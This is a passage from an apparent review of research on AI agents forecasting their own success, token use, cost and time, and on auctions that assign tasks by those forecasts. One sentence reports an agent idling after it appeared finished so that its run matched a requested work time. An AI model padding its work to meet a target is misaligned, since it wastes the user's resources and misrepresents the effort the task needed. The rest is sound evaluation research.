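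Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. They compared this with making the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence drops during the run. With similar numbers of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models they tested, on all three sets of questions.

A forecaster with a high AUROC during a run may still not identify which runs to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two repairs to Django, a Python web framework. The same agent tried each repair ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A forecaster that always gives the first repair a 90% chance of success and the second 10% gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. But it gives every run of the first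 repair the same chance, so it can't distinguish the one that failed from the nine that succeeded. When runs are compared only with other runs of the same task, its AUROC is 0.50.

The AUROCs from Barkan and colleagues, Kaddour and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all mix these two abilities, because they compare runs of different tasks. Some of the good results on Terminal-Bench may come from recognizing hard tasks. That ability is useful, but a buyer would save more money by using it before the run starts than halfway through.

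When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared runs of the same task, early predictors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. In their simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early began to help only once this figure reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Choosing which tasks to use tokens on worked better than stopping runs early.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, found a similar result in 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. In their main collection, 88% of the agents still working after 20,000 tokens had already run a test, and a third had edited code. Even so, a small language model trained to compare good and bad runs of the same task did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50, 95% range 0.48 to 0.51). Restarting also leaves fewer tokens for solving the task. An agent with a limit of 75,000 tokens that restarts after 20,000 has only 55,000 for its second attempt and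 must explore the code again. Letting the first attempt continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 configurations tested.

Both of these studies used outside predictors, so the agents might have had information about their own runs that the predictors missed. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with newer models. It gave GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the last three steps of their own coding runs and asked for the probability of failure. The AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.64, though the tasks again differ. Claude Opus 5 was better at predicting failure in Sonnet's runs, with AUROCs of 0.75 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro.

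Opus's better judgment still lost money on the easier set, because asking a large model for repeated forecasts is expensive. Liang and colleagues show that stopping lowers the cost per solved task only if

g > m + r

where g is the share of running costs that stopping avoids, m is the cost of monitoring as a share of the original running costs, and r is the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stops. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus avoided 16% of the running costs, but its monitoring cost 45% and it stopped 4% of the successes. The cost per solved task rose by 35%.

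On SWE-bench Pro, where each of Sonnet's runs cost more and half of them failed, the same monitor, Opus, reduced the cost per solved task by 27% and stopped 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Sonnet's forecasts about its own runs reduced the cost slightly more, by 29%, but stopped 17% of the runs that would have succeeded. A buyer who mainly wants cheap repairs might accept that loss. If each repair is worth far more than it costs, Opus would be the better monitor, and letting every run finish might be better still.

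## How well do models predict the tokens, money and time a task will take?

Agents usually underestimate how many tokens they will use, but they mostly overestimate how long they will take. GPT-5 made both errors in separate tests. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that it underestimated its token use on software repairs. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave it short writing, reasoning and coding tasks, and its typical forecast was six times as long as the task took.

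### Why tokens mount up

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so at each round the scaffold sends it the whole history again, including the instructions, the model's own replies and the results of its commands. Suppose an agent works for 30 rounds and each round adds 3,000 tokens to the history. The finished history contains 90,000 tokens of text. But the model reads 3,000 tokens in the first round, 6,000 in the second and 90,000 in the last, so its total input is

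3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 3,000 × 465 = 1,395,000 tokens

If each of n rounds adds a tokens, the total input is a × n(n + 1)/2. This growth is quadratic, not exponential as Bai and colleagues call it, so doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the input. This magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose a task takes 30 rounds and each adds 3,000 tokens. An agent that predicts 15 rounds will forecast 360,000 input tokens, about a quarter of the true figure. An agent that counts each piece of text only once will forecast 90,000, less than a fifteenth of it.

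Token use also depends on when text enters the history. If a 10,000-token file first appears in round 6, the model reads it 25 times by round 30, for a total of 250,000 tokens. If it first appears in round 26, the total is only 50,000. *TokenCast* accounts for this in its forecasts by adding n × g tokens when a stretch of work lengthens the history by g tokens and n more calls follow.

Repeated reading is the main reason agents use so many more tokens than chatbots. Bai and colleagues found that an average software repair used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a coding question answered in one reply.

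### What the tokens cost

Re-reading costs less than the token counts suggest, because companies can store ("cache") the work of processing a text and charge less when the model reads it again. When Bai and colleagues ran their experiments, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million tokens of new input, $0.125 per million of cached input and $10 per million of output. The table applies those prices to the 30-round example, assuming the model writes 500 tokens per round.

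| | Tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 90,000 | $0.113 | $0.113 |
| Re-read input | 1,305,000 | $0.163 | $1.631 |
| Output | 15,000 | $0.150 | $0.150 |
| Total | 1,410,000 | $0.426 | $1.894 |

An agent can forecast its token use badly and still forecast its cost tolerably well. For example, an agent that left out re-reading would predict 105,000 tokens and a cost of $0.26. Its token forecast would be 13 times too low, but with caching its cost forecast would be only 1.6 times too low.

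The kind of token that makes up most of the bill depends on the model and its prices. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that re-read input cost more than anything else in every phase of a repair. For Kimi K3, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that output was 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the spending. To forecast its bill, an agent has to predict the mix of tokens as well as the total.

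The cost also depends on whether caching works, which the model usually can't see. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared three coding tools that ran DeepSeek V4 Flash through the same service. The cache supplied 92% to 98% of the input for pi and Codex, but only 2% to 11% for Claude Code. This accounted for about a ninefold difference in cost between Claude Code and pi. With the next version of the model, V4.1 Flash, Claude Code read more than half of its prompt from the cache on 296 of 303 requests. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found that when one company used Claude Code with Claude Opus, 99.3% of input tokens came from the cache, which reduced the cost by 88.6%.

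### How much does one task vary?

The same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on the same task. Bai and colleagues report differences of up to 30 times, but on average the most expensive of an agent's four runs on a task cost about twice as much as the cheapest. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times and found that the highest input token count was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

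These figures agree well with a third measurement. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that repeated runs had a median geometric standard deviation of 1.34. If the logarithms of the runs' costs follow a normal distribution, about two thirds of runs would fall within a factor of 1.34 of the median. The most expensive of four runs would then typically cost 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the most expensive of ten would cost 2.5 times as much.

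This variation limits how accurate any forecast can be. With a spread of 1.34, even a forecaster who knew the middle of each task's range would typically miss by a factor of about 1.26. The models' errors are much larger than that, so chance differences between runs can't be the main cause. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that the wording of the task had no measurable effect on the spread, so more detailed instructions may not make the cost more predictable.

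### Forecasts made after reading the code

In a paper published in April 2026, Bai and colleagues tested how well agents forecast their own token use. They tested eight models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified four times, using the open-source scaffold OpenHands.

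When forecasting, the same agent had its usual tools and could explore the repository and run existing tests, but was told not to write a fix. It divided the repair into stages, such as reading, debugging and checking, and estimated the input and output tokens for each. Each model made three forecasts per task.

The highest correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of its output, so a straight-line fit to those forecasts would explain only about 15% of the variation. Input was usually harder to predict than output, as we would expect if small errors in predicting the number of rounds cause large errors in predicting how much the model re-reads. Kimi K2 was the exception, with the highest correlation for input, 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the other models on both input and output.

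All eight models underestimated both input and output tokens, especially input. Their input forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use rose into the millions, so multiplying every forecast by the same number wouldn't correct them. Random variation between runs probably explains little of the low correlations, because Bai and colleagues averaged token use over four runs. A few tasks with very high token use may explain more, since they strongly affect this kind of correlation. The task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

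Software engineers had rated how long each repair would take a developer, and these ratings had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.32 with the agents' token use. Kendall's tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation for a relationship of the same strength. The engineers' ratings may therefore have predicted token use at least as well as the models' own forecasts did, though the engineers weren't trying to predict tokens.

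The prompt included a worked example with a forecast of 1,268,500 tokens, which might have influenced the answers. Bai and colleagues therefore removed it for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that could still follow the instructions reliably without it. The underestimates grew and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example seems to have helped.

Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 explored so much before predicting that the estimate cost more than twice as much as the repair. The estimate cost 32% as much as the repair for Sonnet 4.5 and less than 6% for GPT-5.2, whose correlations were only a little lower.

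Overconfidence about success might also lower token forecasts, because failed repairs tend to use more tokens. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 tasks that every model solved with the 100 that every model failed. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the failed tasks, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more. In runs that used many tokens, agents often reopened and re-edited the same files. An agent that expects to succeed would not plan for this repetition, but the experiment didn't test whether agents that were more confident of success also gave lower token forecasts.

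### Forecasts made from the bug report

Fradkin and Krishnan's MarketBench asked six models to predict how many tokens a task would take, given only the text of the bug report. All six again predicted too few. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Estimated tokens | Realized tokens | Times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 2,647 | 3,970 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14,774 | 35,820 | 2.4 |
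| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18,333 | 53,085 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,909 | 25,036 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2,595 | 28,276 | 10.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,801 | 55,969 | 31.1 |

Gemini made the largest error and was the only one of the six models whose average predicted chance of success was too high. GPT-5.2-pro looks the most accurate, but its realized count of 3,970 tokens is suspiciously small for an agent that explores a repository over several rounds. Fradkin and Krishnan inferred the realized counts from dollar costs, so this count may be wrong.

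Krishnan and Fradkin report two conflicting median ratios of estimated to actual tokens, 0.02 in the main text and 0.19 in the appendix. The table suggests that 0.19 is more believable. The ratios it implies range from 0.03 for Gemini to 0.67 for GPT-5.2-pro, so 0.02 is below the figure for every model, while 0.19 is near the middle. Their essay about the experiment gives 0.02 as Gemini's ratio, so the main text may present one model's figure as the median for all six. A median of 0.19 means that a typical run used about five times as many tokens as the model had predicted. Reminding the models of past underestimates raised the ratio only to 0.25.

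The GPT models and Gemini predicted between 1,800 and 3,000 tokens, about enough for a single reply with a short explanation and a patch. They may have estimated the length of one answer instead of the total for many rounds of work. That would be an understandable mistake, since the prompt referred to "one full solve attempt" without describing the scaffold.

The size of the error also depends heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.2 forecast 2,909 tokens but used 8.6 times as many in the runs in the table. In the plainer scaffold, it averaged about 87,000 tokens per task on the 50 common tasks, about 30 times the forecast, though some of those tasks included a second attempt. In Codex with a longer time limit, it used 6.4 million tokens per task, over 2,000 times the forecast. An agent that sets its price from such a forecast could lose a lot of money on every job.

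### Estimating what is left during a run

An agent partway through a task should find it easier to estimate what the rest will take, because it can see what it has already used. *BAGEN* tested this by recording complete runs, then showing each model its own run up to a given turn and asking it to give a range for the tokens it still needed or answer "impossible".

In one example in the paper, an agent has a budget of 1,400 tokens to find which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. Its first search identifies J. R. R. Tolkien and uses 420 tokens. The agent then estimates that it needs 450–700 more, and it uses 570. After a second search finds Exeter College, the agent lowers its estimate of the remaining tokens to 120–250, and it uses 180.

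Real forecasts were much less accurate. Among software repairs that eventually succeeded, GPT-5.2 Instant's predicted ranges included the true remaining cost 44% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.7, 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 7% for Qwen3 235B. Opus completed the most repairs, 72% compared with GPT-5.2 Instant's 58%, but was less accurate at estimating their cost.

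*BAGEN* repeated the test on a box-pushing puzzle, on questions that required searching for information, and in a simulated warehouse where the agent managed money, time and storage space. In all 20 combinations of the five models and four settings, the model underestimated what it still needed more often than it overestimated it. In 17 of the 20, this was true at every stage of the run.

Some of these estimates were no better than simple arithmetic. In the warehouse task, *BAGEN* compared the midpoint of each range with a calculation that assumed spending would continue at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage use better than the calculation did, especially early in the run, but the calculation often predicted total spending at least as well as the models.

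The models were also slow to predict that they wouldn't finish within the budget. In failed runs, after using 60% of the budget, they still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish. Their predictions changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Stopping each run at the model's first answer of "impossible" would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These results are more encouraging than those for stopping runs based on stated confidence, perhaps because these agents had a budget and could see how much they had used. However, the savings don't account for the overhead of asking for an estimate at every turn, which turned a saving into a loss for one of the monitors Liang and colleagues tested.

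### Forecasting from outside

*TokenCast*, from September 2026, forecasts an agent's token use without prompting the agent for an estimate. It trains a set of decision trees on past runs and updates its forecast after each call, using information such as the length of the last input, the number of steps left in the agent's plan and the number of calls without progress. Its forecasts for a software repair take about 33 milliseconds in total and use no tokens.

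The test used 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks, with different tasks for training and testing. It compared *TokenCast* with three other outside predictors and with the agents' own forecasts, made as in Bai and colleagues' experiment. The table gives the average error on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent's model | When | *TokenCast* | Agent's own forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before the task | 144,000 tokens | 152,000 tokens |
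| GPT-5.4 | During the task | 80,000 tokens | 126,000 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Before the task | 192,000 tokens | 221,000 tokens |
| Qwen3.8-27B | During the task | 124,000 tokens | 173,000 tokens |

Before the task began, *TokenCast* was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.4, and across all the models and task sets its error was on average 2.2% higher than the best competitor's. Once the agent had made some calls, *TokenCast*'s error was 28% lower than the best competitor's. Both the agent and the outside predictor could use information from the run so far, but the outside predictor used it much better.

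The best competitor is a demanding comparison because it could differ from case to case. A simpler baseline is always predicting the median from past runs. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4's own forecasts had only 6% less error than this baseline, averaged over four kinds of forecast, two for whole tasks and two for single calls.

*TokenCast* also tests the models' ranges more clearly than *BAGEN*, because it asked for ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. Before the task, the agent's ranges contained it only 53% of the time. *TokenCast*'s own ranges were about twice as wide and contained it 82% of the time, so they were also too narrow, but by much less. During the task, the agent's ranges contained the true figure 77% of the time, and *TokenCast*'s did so 91% of the time.

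The outside predictor's advantage depends on having suitable past runs. When *TokenCast* had no training data from a new type of task, its forecasts during the run had 47% higher error than the agent's own. After training on 20 tasks of the new type, its error was 15% lower. An agent's own forecast is therefore most useful when a buyer has no records of similar work.

### Forecasts of time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, October 2026) tested newer models' time forecasts on a much wider range of work. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and include science questions, web research, slide editing, programming and training other models. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 how many minutes each task would take, then timed a separate run with no time limit.

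| Model | Forecasts too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 |

All three models had the same median forecast, although Fable's median run took twice as long as Sol's. Sol's error was larger mostly because it worked faster than it forecast. Its forecasts averaged about three times the actual time (geometric mean), compared with 1.4 times for Astra and 1.3 for Fable. If the logarithms of Sol's errors follow a normal distribution, dividing every forecast by three would reduce its typical error to a factor of about 2.6, the same as Fable's. A similar correction would help Fable very little, because its forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

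The forecasts did rise with the actual times. The slope of log forecast on log actual time was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra, all close to the ideal of 1. Bai and colleagues found flat token forecasts, and the difference may be partly because the tasks in *AgentTime* range from quick questions to hours of work. A model can get a slope close to 1 on such a mixture by recognizing what kind of task it has, even if it can't tell which of two similar tasks will take longer.

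An earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suggests that this is part of the explanation. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to rebuild programs from scratch, using the documentation and a working copy. Both models predicted roughly an hour and a half for most programs. The slopes were only 0.24 and 0.19, so Opus wasn't much better than GPT-5.5 at telling long jobs from short ones. But Opus's usual guess was close to its average time of 85 minutes, and 64% of its forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual time. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and only 1% of its forecasts were that close.

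More information didn't consistently make the forecasts more accurate. In a follow-up on the same kind of task, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol received either the task text alone, the text and the documentation, or both plus access to the working environment. Sol's forecasts became longer as it received more information.

Working for a requested length of time is also different from predicting how long a task will take. When the user asked for a set work time, Astra's typical error was only a factor of 1.18, and 63% of its runs ended within 5% of the request. Astra could check a clock while it worked. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it waited for the time to pass after it appeared to have finished.

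Garikaparthi's study used 68 much shorter tasks, most of which took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The overestimate of 4 to 7 times reported in the study's summary applies only to these two OpenAI models. The small open models OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B underestimated, forecasting 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. Their forecasts had no significant correlation with the results, so these two may have been guessing.

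Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right on random pairs. On 11 pairs chosen so that the seemingly harder task finished first, GPT-5 was right only twice, which suggests that it was judging time by difficulty. This is only modest evidence, because GPT-5 was the worst of four models on these pairs and the differences could be tiny, such as 9.4 versus 10.1 seconds in one pair.

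### Do models answer with human durations?

Garikaparthi's explanation is that models are trained on a lot of text about how long tasks take people, but have no direct information about their own speed. Their speed also depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is, and they don't have access to either. A model might estimate that it will take several minutes to write a function, because a programmer would need that long, then finish in ten seconds.

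In 4,100 separate sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional" would take to do the same tasks. Fable's estimates for a person were about four times longer than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the estimates by only about 10%. The models therefore don't simply repeat a human duration when asked about themselves.

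The models might still start with a human duration and reduce it by too little. On short tasks, neither model expected to be faster than a person, and both overestimated their own time by the largest factor. On long tasks, they expected to be about ten times faster than a person, and their forecasts were more accurate. For a rewrite of LuaJIT, a fast system for running Lua programs, Fable predicted 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. We would expect this pattern if models had learned that AI is faster than people on big projects but not that it is also faster on small ones.

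This explanation rests on indirect evidence and fits some models better than others. In the main *AgentTime* test, Astra overestimated more, if anything, on longer tasks. The two small models in Garikaparthi's study predicted too little time, which is hard to explain by human durations.

Models can be much more accurate when they have some evidence of how much time has passed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.6 Sol how long a finished run had taken. When the record of the run included timestamps and command durations, the model's typical error was a factor of 1.07. Without these clues, the error rose to a factor of 5.4, and it was about 2.6 for Astra and Fable. So the models seem to work out elapsed time from written evidence, and they have little of it before a task starts.

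People tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. The agents make a similar error when they forecast tokens, but they overestimate time.

Agents may predict too many minutes but too few tokens because they plan their work as a person would. A person works slowly but can remember a file after reading it once, while an agent works quickly but re-reads the file at every round. Re-reading can't fully explain the token errors, though, because *BAGEN* counted only new tokens at each turn and the models still mostly predicted too few. They probably also underestimate how many steps they will need, an error similar to the planning fallacy in people.

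## What happens when tasks are assigned on the strength of these predictions?

When a buyer assigns tasks according to models' own predictions, overconfident models get too much of the work and underconfident ones too little. In MarketBench's simulated auctions, Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although each had succeeded on 75 of the same 93 repair tasks. Several auction designs from 2026 try to reduce this problem by correcting the agents' self-reports, paying only for results, or not asking for a probability.

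### The case for a market

Suppose a buyer has 100 tasks, each worth $10 if finished. A strong agent costs $2 per attempt and a cheap one $0.50. Both agents can do 50 of the tasks, only the strong agent can do another 30, only the cheap agent can do 8, and neither can do the other 12. The buyer can't tell which group a task belongs to.

| Rule | Tasks finished | Cost of attempts | Value minus cost |
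|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the strong agent | 80 | $200 | $600 |
| Always use the cheap agent | 58 | $50 | $530 |
| Run both on every task | 88 | $250 | $630 |
| Use the cheapest agent that can do the task | 88 | $89 | $791 |

A market achieves the last result if each agent knows which tasks it can do and bids only on those. Fradkin and Krishnan prove that such a market never does worse than the other three rules. In this example, it gains $191 over always using the strong agent: $92 from tasks that only the cheap agent can do, $75 from paying less for tasks that both can do, and $24 from not attempting tasks that neither can do.

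Fradkin and Krishnan base their case for a market on economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that prices can combine knowledge that no central planner has. The usual alternative to a market is a router, a program that picks a model for each request. A router can easily learn which models answer simple questions. Choosing a model for the next step of a project with dozens of past sessions is much harder, because the router would need to take in all that context.

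The argument depends on the agents' predictions giving the buyer new information about individual tasks. Suppose instead that each agent predicts its average success rate for every task, 80% for the strong agent and 58% for the cheap one. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the buyer pays only for success, the strong agent must charge $2.50 to break even ($2 divided by 0.8), and the cheap agent about $0.86. The cheap agent offers the lower price on every task and gets all the work, so the market produces $530, less than the buyer would have had by always using the strong agent.

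### How a forecast becomes a bid

MarketBench's models didn't name their own prices in the simulated auctions. Fradkin and Krishnan calculated each bid from the model's stated probability p and its token estimate. The agent spends c on tokens whatever happens, receives b if it succeeds and pays a penalty F if it fails. Its expected profit is

p × b − (1 − p) × F − c

Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid:

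b = (c + F × (1 − p)) / p

The buyer draws a random reserve price, the most it will pay, and gives the agent the task if the agent's bid is no higher. If the buyer then pays the reserve price, the bid affects only whether the agent gets the task, so an agent with an accurate forecast can't gain by bidding above or below its break-even price.

The penalty was $2, and reserve prices were spread evenly between $0 and $1. Even without token costs, the bid is above $1 whenever 2 × (1 − p) is greater than p, so a model that states a probability below two thirds can never win. The table shows what would happen to an agent that passes 75 of 93 tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 all did, and states the same probability for every task.

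| Stated probability | Bid | Auctions won | Average profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% (Gemini's mean) | $0.15 | 85% | $0.07 |
| 80.6% (the true pass rate) | $0.48 | 52% | $0.11 |
| 76.5% (Opus's mean) | $0.61 | 39% | $0.10 |
| 63% (GPT-5.2's mean) | $1.17 | 0% | $0 |

The overconfident agent loses money on average whenever the reserve price is between 15 and 48 cents, because it accepts jobs it should refuse. The agent that states 63% refuses every job, including those that would have paid well. Opus's small underestimate costs it less than a cent per task.

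These calculations closely match the 84.6% win rate that Fradkin and Krishnan report for Gemini. GPT-5.2's win rate of 5.4% is more informative. A constant forecast of 63% would never have won, so its forecasts must have risen above 67% on some tasks. This variation didn't lower its Brier skill, so the forecasts must have varied with the results to some extent, though with 93 tasks that could still be luck.

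In each of these auctions, a single model bid against a random price, so Gemini's wins didn't reduce GPT-5.2's. The results could be much more lopsided if the models competed directly. If all the models in the table bid for the same task at those prices, Gemini would win every time with its bid of 15 cents.

The size of the penalty also affects how often each model wins. A $2 penalty is twice the most the buyer would ever pay, so a modest difference in stated probability changes the bid a lot. With a $0.50 penalty, the same constant forecasts would win about 96% of auctions for Gemini and 71% for GPT-5.2.

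### Do the reported profits add up?

Fradkin and Krishnan report that Gemini made a realized profit of $0.303 per task and GPT-5.2 made $0.006. An oracle that bid for GPT-5.2 knowing in advance which tasks it would pass would have made $0.385. That figure is consistent with the average reserve price of 50 cents. Collecting 50 cents on 75 of 93 tasks brings in about $0.403 per task, so a profit of $0.385 leaves roughly 2 cents per task for tokens.

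Gemini's figure of $0.303 is harder to explain. If each failure really cost $2, an agent that bid as Gemini did would earn only about $0.07 per task, even before paying for tokens. It could have earned more by bidding low on the tasks it was going to pass and high on the others, but its forecasts were almost no help in telling them apart. Fradkin and Krishnan also report that the oracle earned several times as much as any real model. That can't be right if Gemini earned $0.303, because an oracle bidding for Gemini could have earned at most $0.403.

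Perhaps the bids include the $2 penalty but the profits don't. Gemini would then have earned about $0.39 per task before token costs, and spending $0.11 on tokens per attempt would reduce that to $0.303. But by the same rule, GPT-5.2 should have earned at least $0.02, unless it failed most of the few tasks it won. Because it's unclear what the profits include, they can't show which model's bidding earned the most, though this doesn't affect the win rates.

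### A live market on 50 tasks

Fradkin and Krishnan also built a market in which the six models bid against each other and the winner did the work. Each model submitted an asking price, its probability of success and an expected completion time. The software then gave every bid a score:

score = p × (value − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost

Each task went to the model with the highest positive score. If that model failed, a different one got the second and last try. Every task was worth 90 internal credits.

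The penalty for failure was a fixed fraction of the task's value multiplied by (0.5 + p), so it rose with the model's stated probability of success. But the score weights the penalty by the model's own stated chance of failure, which weakens this protection against overconfidence. Suppose two equally able agents each ask for 20 credits and have an expected cost of 5, and the fixed fraction is one half. The agent that states 93% scores about 56, while the one that states 63% scores about 20. The second agent couldn't win by lowering its price, since it would score only 33 even if it asked for nothing.

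The charges were also only bookkeeping entries. Fradkin and Krishnan paid all the running costs, so no model or owner lost money on a bad bid.

| Set-up | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Central router, same six models | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, same scaffold | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, stronger scaffold | 37 |

The market's first run solved 29 of the 50 tasks, and GPT-5.2 working alone solved 24. The market solved 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 missed, and GPT-5.2 solved 6 that the market missed. A difference of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). The market also used more tokens per solved task, about 201,000 compared with 182,000 for GPT-5.2, partly because several models had to examine each task before bidding.

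To test whether the bidding had helped or whether having six different models was enough, Fradkin and Krishnan replaced the auction with a single call to GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks and assigned a model to each. The models solved 27 tasks with this central router and 23 in a rerun of the market. Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the market's lower score to Gemini's aggressive bids, which won it more of the work than its results justified.

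The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The market's two runs differed by six tasks, and the router's 27 falls between them. When an agent solves about half of 50 tasks, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about five tasks from chance alone, or somewhat less if both runs use the same tasks. The router also had information that may have been better than the bids, including summaries of each model's reputation. In a further market run, the models saw their own past results before bidding and solved 28 tasks.

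The choice of scaffold mattered much more than any of these ways of assigning tasks, so someone using the weaker scaffold would do better to improve its tools before refining the auction.

A reader commenting on Fradkin and Krishnan's essay points out that handing a long task to a new agent means transferring the conversation, the unfinished work and the constraints, which uses tokens and can lose information. The agent already doing the work therefore has an advantage that isn't reflected in its bid. The 50 repairs don't test this because each one starts from scratch.

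### Scoring price and reliability together

Fradkin and Krishnan suggest a scoring auction, in which the buyer weights each bid by a quality score based on the agent's record and reputation. This would fix the problem that arises when the strong and cheap agents know only their averages. To the buyer, the strong agent's offer is worth 0.8 × ($10 − $2.50), or $6 per task, and the cheap agent's is worth 0.58 × ($10 − $0.86), or about $5.30. The strong agent would therefore get the work despite its higher price.

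A model's past pass rate shows how often it succeeds on average, but is little help in predicting whether it will succeed on the next task. The six MarketBench models had such similar pass rates that a buyer who relied on those rates instead of the models' own forecasts would have almost nothing except price to choose between them.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) applies a scoring auction to companies that sell the use of models, out of concern that sellers who charge for computing have a reason to use too much of it. In the paper's example, a provider can answer 70% of questions correctly at a cost of $0.25, or 90% at a cost of $1. The user values each percentage point at $0.02, so the better answers are worth 40 cents more but cost 75 cents more to produce. But with a 25% profit margin, the provider earns about 6 cents in the cheap mode and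 25 cents in the expensive one. It can choose the expensive mode without losing the user because its only rival is a worse deal either way.

In the auction, each provider bids a price and an expected quality. The winner's price depends on how much more value it creates than the second-best bidder. The rival's best offer, 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50, could leave the user with $0.50 of value. In the first provider's cheap mode, 70% accuracy is worth $1.40, so it can charge $0.90 and keep $0.65 after costs. In its expensive mode it could charge $1.30 but would keep only $0.30. It now earns more by choosing the mode that is better overall. In experiments with Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-derived models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that current pricing was up to 19% inefficient.

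This price also rises with the quality the provider claims. If the provider claimed 95% accuracy for answers that are 70% accurate, it could charge $1.40 for them. Someone therefore has to check the claim, which is feasible for average accuracy over many questions but not for the chance of success on a single repair.

### Correcting the reports before the auction

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, correct each agent's confidence before comparing bids. A planning model first splits a question into a few steps. Each agent then rates its confidence that it can do a step, from 0 to 1, and a calibrator converts the rating into a probability based on how often such ratings were right on similar tasks in the past. The bid is

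bid = (corrected p)^γ − β × cost

where cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent γ is between 0 and 1 and makes small differences between high probabilities matter less, while β controls how much the buyer cares about cost. The highest bid wins. No money changes hands, so this is a routing rule in the form of an auction.

In the main experiments, two models competed on each of five tests, with β set close to zero so that accuracy mattered most. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, except for SPIQA, a test on figures and text from scientific papers, where it shows the percentage of answers with a high score.

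| Test | Best single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.5 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 68.1 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| SPIQA | 48.2 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

The auction did worse than using the better model alone on four of the five tests when bids were based on raw confidence, but better on all five when they were based on corrected confidence. This is the clearest evidence here that overconfident bids can make an auction worse than no auction, and that a buyer can correct those bids without changing the models.

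Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On MMLU-Pro, splitting the question into steps accounts for half of the 3.8-point gain over the single model. The 71.9% score also relied on the system learning from the correct answers as it went, and without that feedback it scored 70.7%.

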